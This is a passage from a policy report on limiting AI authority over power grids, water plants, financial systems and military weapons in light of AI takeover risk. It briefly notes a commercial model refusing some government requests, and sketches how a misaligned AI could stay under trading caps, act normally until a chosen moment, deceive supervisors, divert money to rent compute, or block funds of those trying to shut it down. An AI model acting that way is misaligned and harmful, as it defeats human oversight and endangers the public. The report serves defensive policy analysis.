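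These rules fit AI imperfectly. CIP-004 governs who may access important control systems, with background checks and training that make sense only for people. CISA's advice to give AI its own identity in the logs would at least help an auditor tell an agent's actions from an engineer's. CIP-010 requires companies to record the configuration of their systems and authorise changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can update a model, changing how a tool behaves, without altering the recorded configuration. The utility may then be using a different AI that never went through its approval process.

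The rules for nuclear plants come closer to an outright ban. Long-standing Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulations let only licensed operators handle a reactor's controls, and only a person can hold the licence. Anyone using other equipment that affects the reactor's power needs a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. A plant that let an AI agent work the controls in an operator's place would break these rules. But reactors have long had some automatic controls, and the rules don't clearly exclude AI built into those. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so the wording may change.

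American water utilities face weaker rules. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the instruction that October after states and industry groups sued. State regulators oversee most local electricity distribution because it falls outside the federal definition of the bulk power system.

### Safeguards that hold whatever the AI intends

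Engineers were protecting dangerous equipment from bad commands long before they worried about AI, and their methods also work against a misaligned AI.

*Physical interlocks* make a harmful action impossible or stop it automatically. Suppose a water plant treats 10 million litres a day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre. If its pump can deliver no more than 1.5 kilograms of chlorine an hour, the highest possible dose at a steady flow is 3.6 milligrams per litre, below the US limit of 4. An AI system with full control of the pump could not poison the town with chlorine. But if it could also halve the flow, the dose would reach 7.2 milligrams per litre. It could also turn the pump off and leave germs alive in the water. The plant therefore needs a hard-wired cut-off that stops the pump when the flow is low, and a separate chlorine meter that can close the outlet.

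An interlock that software can change offers much less protection. In 2017, hackers attacked the emergency shutdown controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant with malware called Triton. The controllers had a physical key switch to block reprogramming, but staff had left the switch in the position that allowed it.

Hardware alone can enforce a *one-way data link*, like the one in the grid control room example. A fibre-optic cable with a light source at the plant's end and only a detector at the other can't carry anything back. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes this kind of one-way flow out of the networks that hold a reactor's safety systems. The method suits AI that forecasts or advises, but not AI that has to act on the plant. Software updates still have to get in, often through an engineer's laptop or a USB drive, and a hostile program can enter the same way.

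Manual operation limits how long an intruder's control lasts. In December 2015 hackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. Other utilities can estimate how quickly they could do the same. A utility with 300 substations and 20 crews, each taking an hour per visit, would need 15 hours to restore all power, or 30 hours if it had replaced half its crews with remote control. CISA also wants staff to practise checking an AI's output against other evidence, including voltage readings and their own senses.

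*Separate control centres* help if a failure in one doesn't disable the other. Grid operators keep a backup centre in case of fires and cyberattacks, but an AI system with administrator rights in both centres could disable them together. The backup should use different accounts and be able to run without the AI. Facebook had a similar problem during its outage, when its repair tools depended on the network that had failed.

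These safeguards cost money and reduce flexibility. A pump sized for today's demand may be too small after the town grows, and a one-way link rules out some savings from automatic control. Still, a utility can test an interlock directly, which it can't do with a model's intentions.

### One model in many utilities

Rules applied to one site at a time can miss a danger that exists only across sites. The FERC audits found a version of this problem, in which outside companies and affiliates controlled the plants of several generator operators from one point. Each operator rated its own systems as low impact, which brings far fewer security requirements, although together the plants qualified as medium impact. The usual threshold for a generation control centre is 1,500 megawatts. Five operators with 400 megawatts each would all fall below it, but a company controlling all five would control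 2,000. FERC staff had raised a related concern in 2025, when their advice included checking third parties, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025).

Adding up the megawatts at each control point would fix that mistake but wouldn't show whether utilities rely on the same AI model. Thirty utilities could each keep their own control room and staff while buying AI tools built on the same model. Tracing how a failure could spread, as Stix and colleagues advise, doesn't solve this either, because one utility can't see what its neighbours have bought.

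Germany has already had to correct a shared fault of this kind, though it did not involve AI. Its technical rules once made solar panels disconnect when the grid's frequency rose from the normal 50 hertz to 50.2. This was harmless for a single installation, but by about 2011 panels with the same setting could supply far more than 3,000 megawatts, the largest sudden loss that continental Europe's grid is designed to survive. A small rise in frequency on a sunny day could have switched them all off together. In 2012 the government ordered changes to hundreds of thousands of installations so that they would disconnect at different frequencies.

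The same arithmetic applies when utilities share an AI model. Suppose 30 utilities each let AI control 600 megawatts of generation, and each AI has a fault that disconnects the plants on one day in 1,000. Losing six utilities' plants at once would exceed the 3,000-megawatt limit. If the faults are independent, six or more would occur on the same day about once in five billion years. If all 30 utilities use the same model and its fault strikes them together, the grid would lose 18,000 megawatts about once in three years, even though each utility could truthfully report the same reliability as in the first case.

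A vendor's update can spread such a fault quickly. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. RTO Insider reported that NERC found no effect on the grid, but that its staff called the outage a useful preview of possible cyberattacks. Updating a few utilities at a time would catch many such faults, but would do less against a misaligned model that behaved normally everywhere until a chosen moment. Recovery would also be harder than after a storm, because neighbouring utilities would need the repair crews they normally lend.

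A cap on any one model could be based on how much power the grid can survive losing. Under a limit of 3,000 megawatts, the model in the example could serve five of the 30 utilities. The cap would have to count only power the model could disconnect, so a utility that used the model for forecasts behind a one-way link would add little to the total.

On 17 September 2026 New York's utility regulator opened an inquiry into AI at gas, water and electric companies, a step towards the records that such a cap would need. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports the regulator's concern that wider use creates new risks for critical infrastructure. Utilities will have to report on their AI twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of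 AI* (King, 2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the current uses. The reports could reveal that several utilities depend on the same model if they name the model inside each product. A utility may not know which model that is unless its contract obliges the vendor to disclose it.

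## What limits apply to AI that controls money and markets?

Financial rules that limit the damage any one trader can do long predate concerns about AI takeover. Most of these rules cap the speed, size or losses of trading, and they apply equally to a person, a simple program and an AI system. They do little to restrict which financial jobs an AI may hold.

### Advising, trading and moving money

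AI can have three levels of authority over money. An *adviser* recommends a loan or an investment, and a person decides. A *trader* buys and sells by itself within limits its firm sets. A *controller* runs an institution's treasury, lending or payments, so it can send money to outsiders.

Financial firms most often use AI agents for advice. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulators, published in October. About 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people still made, 46% had agents that acted within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures count firms, so they don't show how much money the agents handle.

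A misaligned AI adviser has influence only through the people who follow its advice, while an AI trader controls large sums directly but usually can't spend them. A trader managing a $100 million portfolio can swap shares for bonds, but the assets stay in the firm's accounts. To get money out, it would have to lose money on purpose, for instance by buying a worthless security at a high price from an accomplice. A daily loss limit of $1 million would cap that theft at $1 million a day, and repeated losses to one counterparty would attract auditors' attention.

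An AI that controls money could use it to rent computing power. If an advanced AI chip rents for $3 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 3,800 of them for a year. The AI could also hire people who don't know who is paying them, or lend on easy terms to companies that come to depend on it. Lending might give it influence for longer than theft would, because each loan would look like ordinary business.

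Unlike stolen weapons, stolen money can be frozen by banks and courts, and it is useful only if somebody accepts it. In February 2016 hackers used the credentials of Bangladesh's central bank to order transfers of $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed blocked about 89% of that, but the $101 million that went out would have been enough to rent thousands of AI chips. About $20 million came back from Sri Lanka after a bank queried a misspelt name, while $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos. Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze, as North Korean hackers showed in 2025 when they took about $1.5 billion of it from the exchange Bybit.

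### Caps on speed, size and loss

Four kinds of control apply whoever makes the decisions.

- *Pre-trade checks.* Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes brokers with direct access to a market block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size looks like a mistake.
- *A kill function.* EU rules require a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately.
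- *Market-wide halts.* US exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except near the end of the day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day.
- *Capital rules.* International standards require banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. They also limit lending to any one group of connected borrowers to 25% of the bank's core capital. A bank with $10 billion of core capital could lend such a group at most $2.5 billion.

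None of these rules bars AI from any activity. EU firms must record which person or algorithm was responsible for a trade, which would help investigators afterwards, but the rule doesn't restrict who or what may make trading decisions.

A preset limit, like an interlock at a water plant, works whatever the system intends, as long as the system can't change it. Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to keep its checks on orders under its own direct control, so a customer's AI can't loosen them. But if the broker puts an AI in charge of its own systems, the same AI may control both the orders and the checks.

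### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the firm's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume had risen from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, for example, the program would have gone from selling 900 a minute to selling 2,700, even with no new long-term buyers. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours.

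A five-second pause worked well as a control. At 2:45:28 the Chicago futures exchange automatically halted trading in the contract, and prices steadied and began to recover.

Individual shares had no such pause. Many automated traders stopped when internal checks meant to protect their firms were triggered, which left almost nobody to trade with. Some shares changed hands at one cent and others at $100,000. The market-wide halt didn't start either, because it then required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones average, which fell about 9%. Today's threshold, a 7% fall in the S&P 500, would have stopped trading, since that index fell by more than 8%. Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from their earlier levels.

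### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the SEC's findings, a technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. Old code on the eighth kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that had already been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning.

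Knight had a $2 million limit on positions in the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. At that morning's average rate, positions would have passed $2 million in under a second. Knight instead relied on people to watch a screen. Staff had also received 97 automated emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Then, trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which spread the fault to those servers.

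A kill function would have stopped Knight's new orders, but it can't undo completed trades. Exchanges cancelled the trades in only six of the 154 stocks. Goldman Sachs bought the unwanted shares at a discount, investors put in $400 million to keep Knight in business, and a rival acquired it the next year. The loss fell mainly on Knight's owners, as capital rules are meant to ensure.

In both failures, the programs traded far too fast or far too much, which caps can detect. But a misaligned trading agent that knew the caps could stay below them.

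### Traders that learn to cooperate

Trading programs can also harm a market without exceeding any limit, as Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They simulated a market in which several programs have some information about an asset's value and repeatedly choose how much to trade. Other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price from the total flow of orders. Each program learns by trying different order sizes and favouring those that have been profitable. The programs can't communicate and have no instructions to cooperate.

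If the programs compete, each trades heavily on what it knows, the price soon reflects that knowledge, and little profit remains. They would earn more if they all traded less heavily. The researchers measured collusion on a scale from 0, the profit under competition, to 1, the profit of a perfect cartel. A program that would earn $10 under competition and $20 in a cartel scores 0.6 if it earns $16. The simulated programs learned to earn more than they would have under competition.

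How the programs did so depended on the amount of random trading. When there was little of it, they learned to respond to a sudden price move by trading aggressively for a while. Since an aggressive trade by any program could set off this punishment, all of them stayed cautious. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could no longer tell from price moves who had done what, but they still became cautious because of a shared flaw in how they learned. When an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, a program avoided such trades afterward and never learned that they were usually profitable.

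Caps on size, speed and loss would catch neither pattern, because the programs trade less than they would under competition and make steady profits. Competition law would also be hard to apply, since it generally prohibits agreements and these programs made none. Other traders are worse off because prices carry less information and large orders become more expensive.

The programs were simple, however, and the rules of their market never changed. Real markets have many more traders, some of whom would profit by trading where the programs held back. In a related experiment, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing sellers, and the models kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Neither experiment involved an attempt to seize power, but both show that separate AI systems can come to act for their joint benefit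 without exchanging messages that a monitor could read.

AI agents that act alike can be dangerous even when nobody profits. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that trading agents could amplify market swings in a crisis by responding in the same way to the same triggers. She said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The same problem could affect bank deposits. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, about a quarter of its deposits, and it failed the next day. If thousands of customers let agents move their savings, a run could start at any hour and take minutes. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sees this as possible even if every agent does what its owner intended.

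### What regulators propose

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, published its final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. It advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when AI agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a draft recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

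A trigger has to cover the running total as well as each payment, as with the grid agent's adjustments, but the guidance leaves such details to firms. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a presentation of the draft, described the practices as a reference for boards and senior managers that was not intended to set an international standard.

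The Bank of England has moved further in a year than the FSB. In April it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and pointed to its tests of whether trading agents copy one another (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). By the end of June, Breeden was saying that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents and that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that this followed years of officials insisting the existing rules were enough. Breeden also raised the idea of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. In September Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor and chair of the FSB, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead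 of regulation* (2026)).

The 2010 flash crash suggests a problem with that proposal. Automated traders deepened the fall when they stopped trading, and switching off AI agents could do the same if they are placing most of the offers to buy. Halting trading for everyone avoids this, but it also stops people who are trying to sell. Breeden's list includes work on simulated markets, which might show in advance whether switching off the agents or halting all trading does less harm.

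British regulators otherwise rely on personal responsibility. The FCA intends to apply its senior managers regime, under which named executives answer for failures in their area (The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025)). This gives executives a reason to supervise their AI agents closely, but it offers little protection against a system that deceives its supervisors. In the FCA's *The Mills Review*, Sheldon Mills expects the danger to shift from harm within one firm to harm across the financial system as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them, but he advises against rushing to write rules.

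American regulators have been more reluctant to impose limits. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software, which would not have banned AI. In an oversight report that December, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's own regulator, listed dangers such as AI agents exceeding their authority or pursuing badly designed rewards. It suggested that firms track what agents do and decide where people must be involved, but it created no new requirements.

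None of these positions would bar AI from any financial post. The closest thing to a ban is the restriction some private financial institutions have placed on outside agents' access to customer accounts. The regulators' most urgent worry is AI that breaks into financial institutions' systems. In an August letter to the G20 governments, Bailey called this cyber risk the "most immediate concern", and he told firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

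### Are financial losses reversible?

The case against a ban is that money is mostly a set of records, which people can correct, whereas they cannot undo a missile strike. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges cancelled the worst trades, and other prices recovered within the hour. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay Revlon's lenders about $8 million in interest but sent them almost $900 million, although three people had approved the payment. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, but in 2022 an appeals court sided with Citibank.

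This is a good argument for letting AI trade and lend under staged access. But Citibank needed two years to recover its money, even though it knew who had it. A system seeking power would spend the money long before a court ruled, and suing for the cash would not undo a bought election or the training of a new model. For treasuries and payments, a list of approved recipients that only people can change would address this risk more directly than a cap on payment size.

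Settlement, the step at which a payment or transfer of shares becomes final, is the harder case because the law deliberately makes it difficult to undo, so that banks can rely on money they have received. The British systems that the Bank of England supervises settle over £1 trillion of securities and handle over £400 billion of payments a day. An AI system that could misdirect 0.1% of the money in those payments could divert £400 million a day. If it could also alter ownership records, it might be impossible to work out what to return to whom.

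Remedies for losses elsewhere in finance also depend on central banks, which lend to banks during a panic and hold the accounts that commercial banks use to pay one another. An AI system that controlled those accounts could stop a government from paying its soldiers, or block the funds of anyone trying to shut it down. Losses elsewhere can be reversed only while someone outside the AI's control has the power to reverse them. This is the strongest reason to ban AI outright from having authority over settlement records, final payments and emergency lending.

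A ban on AI control of money, like one on AI control of grid breakers, would have to exempt ordinary automation. Payment systems already use fixed programs to queue and match transfers, and banks use machine learning to stop suspected fraud in a fraction of a second. A workable rule might let AI hold a single suspicious payment for a few hours but leave decisions on longer freezes, changes to balances and emergency loans to people.

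The ban would disrupt little today, since the Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, but that may change. The Bank of England, which has 5,800 employees, uses about 2,000 agents and expects to have 5,000, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. A ban could still allow agents that summarise reports, which have little power, while keeping all agents away from the payment system.

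## How does military rivalry erode the restrictions?

An army that requires an officer to approve every shot may lose to one that lets weapons fire without approval. By contrast, a central bank that banned AI from the payment system today would give up little, and no enemy would gain from the ban.

Suppose two gun batteries spot each other at the same moment, and their shells take 20 seconds to land. The first needs 30 seconds to fire because an officer checks the target. The second needs only five because its software fires without that check. The second battery's shells land after 25 seconds, before the first has fired. Commanders who lose guns this way will want to drop the check.

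The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes the same pressure on whole armed forces. AI lets one force process information and respond faster, so its adversaries try to match it. All sides then have less time for human judgement, and commanders may act on an AI's recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis.

Speed matters most in artillery duels, in defence against missiles and drones, and in some cyber operations. It matters much less in deciding whether to start a war, and a country whose missile submarines would survive a first strike can wait hours before retaliating. Rivalry is therefore likely to erode human approval of individual shots before it erodes human command of a whole force. Command of a whole force would be far more useful to an AI seeking power. But once thousands of weapons act within seconds, only software can coordinate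 them, so removing human approval of individual shots also weakens human command of the force.

Rival armies can't easily tell whether the other side has kept its restrictions on AI. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but a gun that needs an officer's approval to fire looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight.

### A game between two states

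A simple game shows where this can lead. Two rival states each choose whether to keep or drop human approval, and invented scores show how well each does. If both keep it, each gets 3. If only one drops it, that state gains speed and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both drop it, neither is faster than the other and any crisis between them moves more quickly, so each gets 2.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
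|---|---|---|
| **Keep approval** | 3 (rival 3) | 1 (rival 4) |
| **Drop approval** | 4 (rival 1) | 2 (rival 2) |

A state always gets one point more by dropping approval: 4 instead of 3 if its rival keeps it, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival drops it. Both states therefore drop it and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Knowing the rival's choice would not help, because dropping approval is better either way.

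Accidents can reverse the result. Suppose a state expects to lose 1.5 points because weapons without human approval would sometimes hit its own troops or start a fight by mistake. Dropping approval then gives it 2.5 points if its rival keeps approval and 0.5 if its rival drops it. In both cases, the state would do better to keep approval. If the expected loss is more than 1 point, a state should keep human approval even without a treaty and even if its rival has dropped it.

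Only the losses a government expects will influence its choice. A misaligned system that behaved well until it had enough power would have a clean record, so officials would expect almost no losses from accidents.

A takeover would also harm both countries. Suppose each state that drops approval imposes an expected loss of 0.8 on itself and 0.8 on its rival. Each state still benefits from dropping approval, because it gains 1 and bears only 0.8 of the loss it causes. But if both drop it, each bears an expected loss of 1.6 and ends up with 0.4.

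Some rivalries may be easier to manage. If a government fears falling behind but sees little benefit in getting ahead, being the only state to drop approval might be worth 2.5 to it instead of 4. It would then keep approval if it were more than two-thirds sure that its rival would, so better information about the rival could preserve the restriction. Qi Haotian of Peking University doubts that China and the United States have this kind of rivalry. In his contribution to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), he argues that their rivalry is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both want to use the technology to change the balance in their own favour.

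Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build powerful AI, rather than to deploy it, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, there is a 60% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. The model also includes enmity, again between 0 and 1, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely.

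When two teams know each other's skill, the leader can keep its safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity between them. If it were any more careful, the weaker team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. With the same lead and enmity of 1, it falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

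Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's skill. In the case where better information saves the restriction, the information is about a rival's checks. Knowing that a rival still requires human approval is reassuring, but knowing that its AI is almost as good as yours is a reason to hurry. An agreement between rivals should therefore reveal as much as possible about their checks and as little as possible about their AIs' abilities.

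### The "any lawful use" order

Moving fast on military AI is official policy in the United States. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the game, this amounts to judging that the expected losses are below 1.

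Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July, which would stop suppliers from forbidding lawful military uses. He also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and called for a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. As written, that power extends to the weapon reviews in Directive 3000.09, although the strategy doesn't mention them.

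Thirty days is little time to gather evidence. An agent working at the rate in the grid control room example, 10,000 actions a year, would take about 820 actions in that time. Even if none of them failed, the true rate could still be 36 failures a year.

### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, but the company's terms conflicted with the order because they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had already asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept all lawful uses, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

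Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

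President Trump and Hegseth argued that the commander-in-chief decides how the country fights and that unelected technology executives should have no veto. The Pentagon also considered the restrictions unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also feared that Anthropic could disable a model or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. By his account, the company's leaders said in December 2025 that officials would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. A commander under attack might have had to wait for the company's permission. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology in an operation, though Amodei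 later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

Democratic authority is a strong argument against letting a company decide, but that argument doesn't apply if Congress enacts the same limits. The claim that existing policy was enough is weaker, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also raised the opposite possibility of declaring the company essential to national security and compelling it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth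 barred military contractors from doing business with it. The formal designation followed within days.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges weighed a limited financial harm to one company against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

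Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She cited evidence including an email Michael sent Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose such broad penalties.

Lin also found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. This undermines Michael's fear of sabotage, but it also means the disputed contract terms could have done little to prevent an AI takeover, because Anthropic had no way to enforce them or see whether the Pentagon kept them.

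A week later, Michael insisted that the designation still stood (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation it was reviewing by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making operations fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). This could happen without sabotage, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a task. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

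On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). While the request was pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

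Whatever the court decides, the armed forces have other suppliers. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX have agreed to let the military use their technology on classified networks for all lawful purposes, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. Anthropic's refusal affected which models the Pentagon uses but did little to limit what it may use AI for.

### A command built around autonomy

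When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system designed to adapt as fast as possible, more than for any one type of drone. Vincent reports that the command will both buy and use weapons, and will have powers similar to a military service's.

The Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to choose its commander by 7 January. It needs legislation to set the command up fully, and Liang notes that the Senate committee's draft defence act would create a similar one. Vincent reports that the planners wrote in November that, if Congress doesn't act, the secretary could delegate powers he already has.

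Such a command could make restrictions harder to bring back. A four-star officer will lead it, and the services are creating career paths for specialists in autonomous weapons. These people will have professional reasons to oppose rules that slow their weapons down. A single headquarters could also be well placed to enforce limits, since it would be answerable for accidents, but the deadlines Vincent lists concern legal powers, careers and the choice of commander.

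### Pressure from China, Russia and Ukraine

American officials can point to real competition. Qi writes that President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of China's armed forces, which are due to complete their basic modernisation by 2035. The United States and China each feel pressured by the other's new deployments and respond with at least as much effort, because neither is willing to appear weak. Qi warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security".

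Chinese officials also call for restraint. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that countries should ensure "autonomous machine killing does not occur" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). But speeches are weak evidence of what software the Chinese armed forces run.

Governments have become less willing even to promise restraint. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint for responsible military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, while China abstained, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the declaration. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the United States and China declined to sign, although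 the text was not binding.

In Ukraine, jamming as well as speed creates pressure to automate. An operator can approve a drone's attack only while the radio link works, and both armies jam these links. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that drones able to steer themselves over the last part of the flight hit their targets 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for drones that people flew all the way. This kind of automation is compatible with human authorisation, because a person can still choose the target before the link fails. But the drone then carries its own camera, recognition software and steering, so letting it choose the target as well mainly requires a software change.

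According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone can already attack targets without human approval. Ukraine has an interest in showing that it needs similar weapons, but a Ukrainian commander who believes the claim has a reason to drop human approval whether or not it is true.

### Armies also fear their own weapons

Rivalry can erode the restrictions only so far, because an unreliable weapon endangers the army that uses it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. Accidents like these give armies a reason to keep human checks even if their enemies don't.

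The risk of accidents gives states less reason to keep human approval as the technology improves. If a state's expected accident losses start at 1.5 points and fall by 0.2 a year, they go below 1 in the third year, and dropping human approval becomes the better choice. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons would weaken in the same way, because it rests mainly on the models not being reliable enough yet. Better reliability would remove that objection, but a system that hides its goals would be no less dangerous.

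### Restraints that lasted and restraints that didn't

The closest historical parallel is a 1936 agreement that required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. To do that, the submarine had to surface and give up its main protection. Germany dropped the rule within months of the outbreak of war in 1939, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Following the rule put a navy at an immediate disadvantage, as requiring human approval does in a duel between batteries.

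Restraint on poison gas lasted longer. The main powers in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks, but apart from isolated cases they didn't use them against each other on the battlefield, because each expected the other to retaliate in kind. Iran couldn't retaliate in kind when Iraq attacked it with gas in the 1980s, and other governments did little to punish Iraq. An army that stops requiring human approval for its AI's decisions has less to fear from retaliation, because its enemy may not know about the change.

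Secrecy also undermined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret programme for nearly two decades.

Inspections don't guarantee that a treaty will last. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces and let each side inspect the other's, but it expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries about the nuclear buildup of China, which was never a party to the treaty. An agreement between two states can therefore fail partly because a third is arming. A pact on military AI between Washington and Beijing would face a similar problem with Russia.

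### Checking what software a rival runs

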